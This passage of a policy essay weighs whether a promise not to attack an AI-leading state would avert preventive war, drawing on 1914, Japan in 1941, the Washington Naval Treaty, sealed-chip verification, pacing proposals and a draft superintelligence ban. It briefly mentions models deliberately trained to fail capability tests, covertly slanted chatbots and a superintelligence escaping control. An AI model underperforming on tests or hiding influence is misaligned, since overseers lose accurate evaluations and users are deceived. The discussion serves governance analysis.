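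A trusted no-attack commitment would mainly affect the last variable, and only part of it. Burdette and Demelash treat a future conflict as inevitable if the follower expects either an armed attack or excessive demands from a stronger rival. The commitment rules out an attack, but a leader could still make excessive demands and back them by threatening to withdraw its AI.

The leader may be more likely to attack than its rivals. Burdette and Demelash found preventive war more probable as a way to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, their revised version, repeats the finding for preventive attacks in general. A state that already has AGI is better able to attack and has a monopoly to lose. This is the strongest argument for a no-attack commitment in the debate over preventive war, because the commitment forbids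 the leader from attacking to keep its monopoly. It would do much less to prevent an attack by a desperate follower.

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues doubt that the threat behind mutual assured AI malfunction is credible. Using only conventional weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. Neither is likely to have intelligence good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. The lack of a threshold is an even bigger obstacle when the lead is peaceful, because a follower might hear of a huge training run but would have no clear point at which to decide that a rival's economy had become too large.

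A follower may also prefer copying the leader's AI to going to war. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy the result and put it to better use. In that case, bombing the laboratories would be counterproductive, while spying on them would be a priority. A no-attack commitment that banned espionage would give China less reason to wait.

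In the same collection, Fearon adds that hacking could make governments more cautious about starting wars. A commander who suspects that an enemy is inside his systems cannot be sure any complicated operation will work. If both sides are equally exposed, this uncertainty discourages either from attacking. It would not restrain a leader whose AI could find and remove every intrusion.

### Beliefs and how to change them

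The follower acts on the share it expects, which may be far from the share it would get. Mueller therefore thinks that the stability of an AI race depends more on leaders' expectations than on how close AGI is or what it will do. Clark reports that RAND researchers found belief in AGI's power most dangerous when leaders also expect the first state with AGI to stay ahead. Mueller advises a leading state not to oversell AGI to an insecure rival, but he concedes that the American government has little influence over how AGI is described compared with companies that need to attract investors.

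Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in her chapter that the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI when states cannot tell how far their rivals have progressed. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Such a race would address Fearon's problem of misjudgement but aggravate the commitment problem, because a follower that could clearly see the leader's rapid progress would know what it was about to lose. Transparency helps most when the leader's actual progress is less alarming than its rivals had assumed.

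Mueller groups the ways to avert an attack into three strategies: protect and preempt, threaten and respond, and reassure and reward. A no-attack commitment would affect each differently.

Protecting means hardening data centres, hiding them, dispersing them or building spares, so that an attack is unlikely to succeed. The commitment allows all of this, but the leader has to pay for it in advance, and an attacker can target whatever is left unprotected. Preempting, which means disabling the rival's weapons before it uses them, would break the commitment.

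Threats of retaliation cost less but are hard to make believable against small attacks. A state losing the race might also accept losing a data centre in return for destroying one of the leader's, if the leader's was worth more. Retaliation also requires knowing who was responsible. A missile is easy to trace, but a training run can fail because of sabotage, a software fault or bad chips. A leader bound by a no-attack commitment would need a clause letting its AI systems respond to an attack, and rivals would worry that it might invoke the clause after an accident.

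Rewards make waiting more attractive. Mueller's examples include joint AI development and exchanges of technology between American and Chinese companies. Such benefits work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well, and when neither side gains much by reneging. In the illustration, they raise q. Rewards are his only strategy that addresses the loss itself. His strategies also conflict with one another. Sharing technology makes a rival better able to attack, and dispersing data centres to protect them removes the vulnerability that might have reassured the rival.

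### Four declining powers

Germany's decision to go to war in 1914 is the standard example of preventive motives. Russia had begun a programme that would greatly enlarge its army by 1917, and French loans were paying for railways to carry that army west. The German foreign minister later recalled that Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff, told him in the spring of 1914 that Germany should fight while it still had a chance of winning. Historians still disagree about how much fear of Russia's growing strength mattered compared with Germany's wish to support Austria-Hungary or to expand.

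Germany's economy was doing well, and the industrialist Hugo Stinnes had argued in 1911 that a few more years of peace would make the country the economic master of Europe. Its generals feared a rival's troops and railways. A no-attack commitment would have permitted both, since building up an army is not an attack. The case is good evidence that a state may fight over military growth that breaks no promise, but poor evidence that it would fight over an economic lead.

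The pressure on Japan in 1941 was closer to the permitted routes. The United States froze Japanese assets that July, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and the freeze soon became an oil embargo. Japan had been getting roughly four-fifths of its oil from the United States and had less than two years' supply in reserve. The United States wanted Japan to withdraw from China. Japanese leaders knew that the American economy was several times larger than theirs and that their fleet would grow weaker with every month they waited. They attacked in December. Mueller cites this as a case of strategic desperation driving a state into a disastrous war.

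In the illustration, a state with only a 30 per cent chance of winning fights if it expects to keep less than 11 per cent of the prize. Japan's leaders seem to have seen their choice in similar terms. Their case also shows that a supplier that uses a chokepoint to demand a vital concession may provoke a war, which the victim would have to start before its reserves ran out. But Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and the embargo was a response to its expansion. A country cut off without having attacked anyone might look for other suppliers before it considered war.

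Britain let the United States overtake it. The American economy passed Britain's in the 1870s. In 1896 Britain accepted arbitration over Venezuela's border under American pressure, and in 1901 it gave up its claim to a share in any canal across Central America. It then withdrew most of its warships from American waters. British leaders saw the new German fleet as a more urgent danger, and Canada would have been very hard to defend. They also expected the United States to leave most of what they valued alone. The change took decades, so the two governments could settle their disputes one by one.

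The Soviet Union declined without going to war with the United States, even though it lost far more than Britain did. Its economy was perhaps half the size of America's and was falling behind in technology. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev let the governments of its eastern European allies fall, and two years later the union dissolved. Its nuclear weapons made an invasion very unlikely even if it retreated, while a war could have destroyed it.

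The outcome looked less certain a few years earlier. In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, used a computer model to compare Soviet power with American power, which it set at 100. Analysts considered a Soviet score of 60 safe and 40 dangerously low. By 1984 the score had dropped to 45, according to a 1990 review by an American presidential advisory board. Soviet leaders were then so worried about a surprise attack that they had agents abroad watching for signs of one. The score included economic strength, so falling behind peacefully was adding to their fear of attack. A believable promise not to attack might have helped, because much of the fear was of an American first strike.

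### Studies of many cases

Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) lists 16 cases from the past five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war. The figure is a weak guide to the risk today. Allison chose cases in which the rivalry was already serious, and it is often debatable which state was rising. He treats Germany as the rising power in 1914, but German generals believed their country was in decline. Neither of his two cases since 1945 led to war.

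Broader studies disagree about whether declining states go to war to forestall their decline. *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War* (Douglas Lemke, 2003) found little sign that they do. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson, 2015) argued that researchers should study the shifts in power that leaders could have foreseen, not the ones that later happened. Using estimates of expected shifts, it found that larger ones made war more likely. Expected shifts are the better test of the theory, because a successful preventive attack stops the shift from happening and so keeps it out of the data.

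Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent's *Graceful Decline?* (2011) examines what great powers do once they are clearly falling behind. The declining power cut back its commitments in at least 11 and perhaps 15 of 18 cases since 1870. This supports Burdette and Demelash's low estimate, but these declines took years, and none resembled the sudden collapse in relative advantage that an intelligence explosion might bring.

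Attacks on nuclear programmes offer a closer parallel, because they target a technology before it matures. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers such attacks between 1941 and 2000, and finds that states were more likely to attack, or to consider it, when they had recently fought the target country or when that country's government was highly authoritarian. The United States considered striking China's programme before China's first test in 1964, but decided against it. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. None of the countries hit had nuclear weapons. A leader in AI with no nuclear deterrent would thus have more to fear from sabotage than the United States or China does.

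None of this research isolates a purely peaceful lead. Much of it measures power with indexes that combine industry, population and armed forces, so it cannot show whether wealth alone would have caused the same wars.

### When the promise would defeat itself

A no-attack commitment could make war more likely if it sped up the lead that the follower feared. A leader that felt safe might stop paying to disperse and protect its data centres, and instead buy more chips and build wherever electricity was cheapest. It would then pull ahead faster, and its data centres would be fewer and easier to attack.

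The danger of war would be greatest between the time the follower became convinced that the lead would last and the time it lost the means to fight. A leader could get through this period without war by growing slowly or by sharing enough of its gains. A promise not to attack, even if perfectly kept, is least likely to prevent war when the leader grows rapidly and shares nothing. The risk would be higher still if the follower thought a limited attack could destroy the lead.

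Whether sabotage by the follower would break the commitment depends on the method and on how the drafters defined an attack.

| Act by the follower | Does it break a promise limited to AI systems? | Does it break the UN Charter's ban on force? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written code that burns out a data centre | Yes | Probably |
| A missile strike carried out without AI | No | Yes |
| Corrupting training data so that a model turns out worse | Disputed | Unclear, since nothing physical breaks |
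| Stealing a model's weights | Only if the text covers espionage | Probably not |
| Refusing to sell materials for chips | No | No |

A promise about AI systems would not cover the missile strike or any other use of a follower's ordinary weapons, which it would probably have to rely on. Drafters could close this gap by forbidding attacks on AI infrastructure by any means. That would resemble Mazarr's proposal that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI development.

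The follower would give up more than the leader under a ban on sabotage. A follower that would suffer 3 units of harm from war and expects a fifth of the future prize would not go to war but might well try sabotage. Without sabotage, it would have no remedy worth using and would have to accept decline. It might sign the ban while it still expected to catch up, then look for a way out once it no longer did. A follower that would suffer only 1 unit of harm from war would be more dangerous, because the ban would leave it to choose between decline and full-scale war.

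Inspectors who checked only whether each side was keeping the promise could miss these changes, since the follower might comply fully until the day it attacked. Its spending would give earlier warning, because a state that expects to fight soon takes money from the laboratories, power stations and training it would need for long-term competition, and uses it to buy ammunition and make its forces ready to fight at shorter notice. Its officials might also start to describe the lead as permanent, or track their country's decline against a set danger level, as the KGB did.

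In negotiations, the follower might lose interest in sharing the gains from AI and ask only for limits on the leader's growth, which would suggest it no longer believed any offer about the future. Unexplained failures at the leader's data centres would be a later sign, particularly if they clustered around large training runs. Stockpiles are harder to interpret, because a country that merely feared a cut-off would also store fuel and spare chips. Reserves for hospitals and power grids would be reassuring, while a sudden build-up of military fuel would look more like Japan's position in 1941.

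## Whether the promise could be widened to limit the lead itself

A follower that asks for limits on the leader's growth wants a say in how far ahead the leader can get, as well as a rule about how the leader behaves. States could move towards limiting the lead by adding further promises to a no-attack commitment. The table lists six, from narrowest to broadest.

| Added promise | Permitted routes it would close | What inspectors would have to measure | Who loses most |
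|---|---|---|---|
| No coercion or covert influence | Threatened cut-offs and hidden persuasion | Withdrawn services, altered models, concealed messages | States whose companies supply others |
| Sharing access or profits | Access narrows the research lead; profits close no route | Whether the leader shares its best model or reports its true profits | The leading companies and their investors |
| Pacing development | None, though it slows research and growth | When developers use new models to build the next ones | The leader, if rivals go on copying |
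| Capping relative capability | Research, and part of growth | Chips, training runs, test results | The leader, and any state the cap fixes in a lower place |
| Joint development | Research, among the members | Secret projects outside the shared one | Private developers and states left out |
| Banning superintelligence | Research beyond the present frontier | Chips, training runs, researchers | The leader, and anyone the forgone AI would have helped |

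A broad promise does not include narrower ones. If two states banned superintelligence, each could still cut off the other's hospitals from the AI they already used, unless both had also promised not to.

### Coercion and covert influence

The narrowest addition would ban economic coercion. General international law has no such rule, since the International Court of Justice found no customary ban on economic pressure in its Nicaragua judgment. The drafters would have to distinguish coercion from ordinary business. A supplier might end an AI service because the customer had stopped paying, because the model had a security flaw, or because the supplier wanted a territorial concession, and it would be unlikely to admit the last motive.

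Requiring notice before a cut-off would avoid the argument about motives, because an inspector would only have to compare the dates of the notice and the cut-off. It would also reduce the damage. In the earlier example, Europe relied on foreign AI for half its work and needed two years to replace it, so it lost half a year's output after a sudden cut-off. With a year's notice, it could replace half the service first and would lose only an eighth of a year's output. The clause would need an exception for dangerous models, though, and a government could abuse that exception. Washington gave a safety reason for its cut-off in June 2026.

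A ban on covert influence would have to allow open argument, because every embassy engages in it. Audits could catch a hidden slant in a chatbot, but not a social media campaign whose sponsor nobody can trace. The United States would give up the most leverage over AI services, and China would give up leverage over rare earths if the ban covered materials. Both countries could still grow and invent as fast as they liked.

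### Sharing profits or access

Sharing profits would make a follower richer without restoring the balance. In the earlier example of two blocs growing apart, the leader's output eventually reached 6,000 and the follower's 118. If the leader then handed over a tenth of its output, the follower would be six times as rich but would still have only 12 per cent of the total. The leader could also stop paying at any time.

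Access to the leader's AI does more to narrow the gap, but a rented service also makes the follower dependent. Engineers may be able to avoid that dependence with special chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. This processor could encrypt a model so that it ran only on named chips, certify how much computing had gone into training it, or refuse a job that broke agreed rules. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could destroy the AI chip. Nobody has built a complete version, and Petrie and colleagues expect early ones to compromise on security.

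Aarne and Petrie (2025) explain in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* how a leader could share a model by sending an encrypted copy to sealed chips of this kind in the rival's own data centres. The rival could use the model privately but could not copy it or remove its safeguards, and the leader could not take it back. The leader might even charge a market price.

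Forcing the leader to share is harder, because a chip cannot easily detect whether its owner has sent a model abroad. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect states to enforce sharing by other means. Inspectors would also need to know that the leader was not keeping a better model for itself. Even if the leader shared honestly, it would keep an advantage, because a rival with a tenth as many chips could run only about a tenth as many copies.

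### Pacing

Pacing means slowing AI development so that safety work and governments can keep up. It has become the most prominent proposal of 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter about it (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

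The letter recognises rivalry between states, saying that every company "and country" is under intense pressure not to slow down alone (Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). But it asks the American government only to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. The letter sets no speed and does not say how large a lead any country may have, so it would help with rivalry between states only if governments used the tools for that purpose.

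Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off slowing down together but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. The comparison fits companies that mainly fear losing control of AI, but it works less well for a state that expects to win, which may prefer a race to a joint slowdown. If it does, even perfect proof that its rivals had slowed would not persuade it to join them.

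A speed limit that applies equally to everyone would also affect the leader more than its rivals. In the earlier example of a research lead, a nine-month copying delay left the rival 7.5 years of ordinary research behind. Halving the leader's speed would halve that gap, as long as copying did not slow down too. The limit would also give a nervous rival more time before its position became hopeless, which would make preventive war less tempting.

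In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI capabilities had to improve more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. On 30 November he proposed principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside companies who have access like an employee's, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

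The speed limit is the most concrete proposal. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes a law that would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and is delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

Amodei's plan addresses safety but does little about rivalry between states. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him rejecting a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants American companies to be more careful while the United States stays ahead, but these aims conflict if China does not slow down as well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimated that if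 the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If each day of waiting delayed progress by a day, two or three waits of 60 to 90 days would use up that lead. The actual delay would be smaller, because a company can do other work while it waits.

Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, criticises the plan for relying on a domestic slowdown. He thinks making AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so China has to agree to slow down too. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing.

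Other critics distrust the proposal because of who is making it. Responding to the September essay, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules in their own favour. But VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called for strict limits on the same day.

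Self-interest explains some parts of the plan better than others. A rich company can afford audits more easily than a new one, but whoever has the best model loses the most from a waiting period. The more immediate obstacle is political. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) found little urgency in Washington in September, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the new version was poorly received outside Anthropic.

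### Capping how far ahead a state can get

Aarne and Petrie address rivalry directly with what they call a balance-of-power guarantee, a promise that stops one state getting too far ahead in AI. The guarantee can involve sharing models, a joint project or various kinds of limits.

States could cap what goes into a model, such as its size, the amount of training data or the number of operations used to train it. Sealed chips could add up the operations across many data centres and certify the total without revealing how the model worked. Such a cap is relatively feasible, but it doesn't limit improvements in algorithms. A state with more chips could use them to run AI researchers that find better algorithms, then build a stronger model within the same cap.

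A cap on all the computing power in a state's data centres would also restrict how widely the state could deploy AI, so of all the limits, this one comes closest to closing the economic route. It would not need sealed chips, since governments could track advanced chips from the few factories that make them.

Alternatively, states could cap what models can do, as measured by tests. This would limit the lead most directly, but a developer can train a model to do badly on the tests on purpose, and nobody has a test that reliably prevents this. Two states with equally capable models would still be unequal if one could run ten times as many copies.

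Mutual vetoes could work by requiring the processor in each sealed chip to have a regularly renewed licence, and letting each bloc refuse renewal for the other's chips. Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use the veto often, but it would give a follower leverage to demand that the leader slow down or share its technology. They describe it as a less explosive version of mutual assured AI malfunction, the standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects.

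A veto over all chips would let each side switch off the AI in the other's hospitals and banks, creating the kind of chokepoint that a ban on coercion is meant to remove. A veto over only unusually large training runs would avoid this, but Aarne and Petrie expect it to be harder to implement.

Their last option would limit armed forces instead of AI. States would agree to keep their forces at roughly the present size and not build huge fleets of drones, for example. Other states could check this fairly easily, and it would preserve a rough military balance if an AI lead could increase military power only through new weapons. Aarne and Petrie admit that the guarantee might no longer be enough if the states' technology and economies diverged greatly. They add that AI might strengthen a military without any new equipment, through better strategy, hacking or persuasion.

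The options that use sealed chips depend on nobody tampering with them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors take apart one finished device in every thousand, chosen at random. If a state has compromised n devices and inspectors sample a share p, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a thousand, inspectors have a 63 per cent chance of detecting at least one bad device when there are 1,000, but only about a 10 per cent chance when there are 100. This gives some protection against a secret training project, which needs a great many chips, but almost none against the theft of a shared model, for which one compromised device might be enough.

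A flaw in the common design would be worse than a few bad chips, because a state that discovered it might remove the limits on all its own chips while its rivals' chips stayed limited. If changing the rules required every member's signature, that state could also block the repair. The cap would then have helped create the lead it was supposed to prevent. One precaution is to put two processors in each device, one from each bloc, and have the device lock if their outputs differ.

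### What happened when states capped their navies

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the best-known attempt to fix the relative strength of rivals. The United States, Britain and Japan were in an expensive race to build battleships. Together with France and Italy, they agreed to limit the total tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers.

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Ratio for capital ships |
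|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 1.67 |

The treaty worked within those limits for over a decade. The parties scrapped or cancelled dozens of capital ships and, with a few exceptions, stopped building new ones. They managed this without inspectors because a battleship has no civilian use and takes years to build in a known shipyard.

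Competition shifted to the types of ship whose numbers the treaty did not limit, including cruisers. The treaty did limit each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns. Navies promptly began building cruisers of the maximum size, and several of Japan's were well over it. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to agree on cruiser numbers, but the London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the three largest navies. A cap on AI training would invite a similar shift, with developers using their chips to search for better algorithms instead.

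Japan's navy had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage. The government accepted 60 per cent in return for American and British promises not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific. The bargain was good for Japan in one respect, since the United States had an economy several times larger and could have paid for a far bigger fleet. Many Japanese officers nevertheless saw the ratio as a humiliation. They gained influence in the 1930s, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the size the treaty had allowed.

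The treaty had limited warships but not steelworks. When the United States decided in 1940 to enlarge its navy by about 70 per cent, it had the industry to do so. Japanese planners put their own fleet at roughly 70 per cent of American strength in late 1941 and expected it to fall to about 30 per cent by 1944. Aarne and Petrie worry about this kind of failure. A cap on weapons holds back the richer state only while the cap lasts, and what happens afterwards depends on the economic gap.

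The ratio was only one of the reasons Japan left. It had seized Manchuria in 1931, and its military was taking control of policy at home. But its departure is a warning that a follower may abandon a cap that favours it if its leaders care more about equal rank than about how much worse off they would be without the cap.

### What inspectors could not count

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists who study arms control, doubt that states could inspect AI the way they once counted ships. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they argue that whether arms control can work depends on how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is built into a country's armed forces and economy.

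States accepted nuclear inspections because a visit to a power station reveals little about tanks or aircraft. But the same AI model can plan deliveries or direct drones, so an inspector would have to examine its algorithms, training data and uses, which would reveal trade secrets and military weaknesses throughout the country. Two governments might both want a limit and still refuse the inspections needed to check it. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of hard-to-distinguish uses and revealing inspections the "dead zone" for arms control.

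They expect AI to pull other technologies into the dead zone. A military could convert farm drones for scouting within hours. A self-steering cargo ship needs no crew quarters, so one carrying missiles might look just like one carrying grain.

One proposal is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable. Members could put cryptographic marks in military systems, run them on separate hardware or require them to explain their decisions. States outside the cartel would have to follow the same standards to get advanced military AI. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid losing markets.

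The cartel would help states see each other's weapons, but it would not limit a civilian lead in growth or research. Vaynman and Volpe also concede that it would work only if reaching AGI first does not bring a massive advantage and any secret lead stays short and small. The rivals would therefore have to be close already.

Their objection is strongest against limits on military AI and drone fleets. A cap on all of a state's chips would not require separating military chips from civilian ones, but it would still require access to military data centres, unless sealed chips could certify the total without revealing what they were computing. Petrie and colleagues designed their system for this, but no government has yet trusted such a device with its secrets.

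Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the comparison with weapons altogether. They see the race as industrial competition over computing power, chip factories, talent and energy, and argue that arms control was never designed to count these. A state can also make up for a shortage of one input with more of another. The same model can write a legal brief and then help a criminal steal passwords, without any change that an inspector could see.

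They also expect a treaty to bind only the United States, because American courts would hold American companies to it while China would cheat, as Germany did after Versailles. They think slowing everyone down would favour China, which is behind in models and hardware. Instead, they want the United States and its allies to withhold chips, chip-making tools and expertise from China. According to a note at the end, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing the industrial argument, and the two authors edited it.

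The point about who benefits agrees with the arithmetic of pacing. The claim about counting is harder to accept in full, because their own policy requires the United States to know where advanced chips go. If smuggling defeats a cap, it also weakens an export ban. They acknowledge that current controls leak, citing a Singapore case in which prosecutors accused three men of lying about the destination of AI servers. Chips are still much easier to count than talent or ideas. They cite estimates that the chokepoints will last five to ten years, during which a cap on chips might also work.

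### A shared project

Joint development would put all frontier development into one international project, removing the need to compare rival models. Its members would receive the same model at the same time, so none could gain a research lead over the others. Sealed chips could help confirm that no member was running its own secret project.

Members would still differ in what they could do with the result. A country with more factories and data centres could grow faster, and countries outside the project might come to depend on it. Private developers would lose the most, since the project would take over their main business.

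Aarne and Petrie call a joint project a significant political demand but think something like it could grow out of sharing or vetoes. One advantage over sharing a finished model is that a follower's scientists would learn how to build the model, so they could continue from where the project stopped if it collapsed.

### A ban on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted the most detailed ban. They mainly fear that a superintelligence would escape control and cause human extinction, and they want to halt its development until it can be made safe, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council that could later admit other countries.

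The agreement would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, each doing about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations but only about a week to pass 10²², so a small group could break the approval rule on unmonitored machines.

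Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. By the estimate they use, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the upper limit would match one that needs 243 times as much computing today. Inspectors would enforce the research rules through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

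The ban is meant to improve safety, but it would also affect rivalry between states. It would close much of the research route, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the ban's drawbacks. The other routes would stay open because states could keep using existing AI. The state with the most chips could still deploy it more widely, slant its answers or withdraw it from customers.

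Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting a forbidden project. Disrupting it by sabotage or bombing would conflict with a no-attack commitment, so the drafters of a combined agreement would have to specify when members could attack a violator's data centre. Each state would worry that a rival might invoke the exception falsely.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for a ban does not exist. The AI Safety Newsletter reports a poll in which about two-thirds of American adults said nobody should create superintelligence at least until it is proven safe and controllable. The pollsters released it alongside an open letter calling for a prohibition. Critics such as Dean Ball objected that the letter did not explain how to carry out a moratorium. Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of agreement can motivate people to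 work out the details. The draft by Scher and colleagues supplies many of those details, but nobody knows whether Americans would still support a ban that sent inspectors to interview researchers.

### When states care who gains more

Even if inspectors could measure everything, the parties would have to accept what a deal did to their relative positions. Political scientists argued about this in the years around the end of the Cold War. Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), held that a state may refuse a profitable deal if its partner would profit more. He expressed a state's satisfaction as

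U = V − k(W − V)

where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is how much it minds the difference. Suppose an AI deal would give the follower 4 and the leader 10. The follower is better off accepting only if k is below two-thirds. A cap that gave each of them 3 would satisfy the follower whatever its k, but the leader would lose 7 compared with the first deal.

Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that this problem shrinks quickly once there are more than two states. A simplified version of his argument adds four other rivals that gain nothing from the deal. The follower still gains 4 while the other five states gain an average of 2, so the follower moves ahead of most of its competitors. This could describe a European country deciding whether to share in American AI, but it fits China less well because China measures itself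 mainly against the United States.

Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) models why states that care only about their own welfare would mind the difference. In the model, they cooperate when war would be too damaging to consider, but refuse unequal deals when it is a real option, because a partner that gains more now can use its strength against them later.

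On Powell's account, a trusted no-attack commitment should make unequal deals easier to accept. But if the leader could still use its wealth to cut off a follower's AI or secretly sway its officials, the follower would have reason to worry about the leader's larger gains. A ban on coercion and covert influence would remove much of that reason while letting the leader keep growing. Such a ban may therefore be worth more to a follower than its narrow scope suggests, unless the follower wants equal rank for its own sake, as Japan's officers did.

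A follower would do better to press for a cap on the lead early, while its economy and armed forces still give it leverage. The leader also has most reason to agree then, since it cannot yet be sure of staying ahead. Aarne and Petrie contrast balance-of-power guarantees, which would limit the lead, with sovereignty guarantees, which protect a rival's independence and nuclear deterrent but let the leader pull ahead. Leaders would much prefer sovereignty guarantees. A follower that accepted one might find years later that the leader was working on a threat nobody had foreseen, and by then the follower would have little to bargain with.
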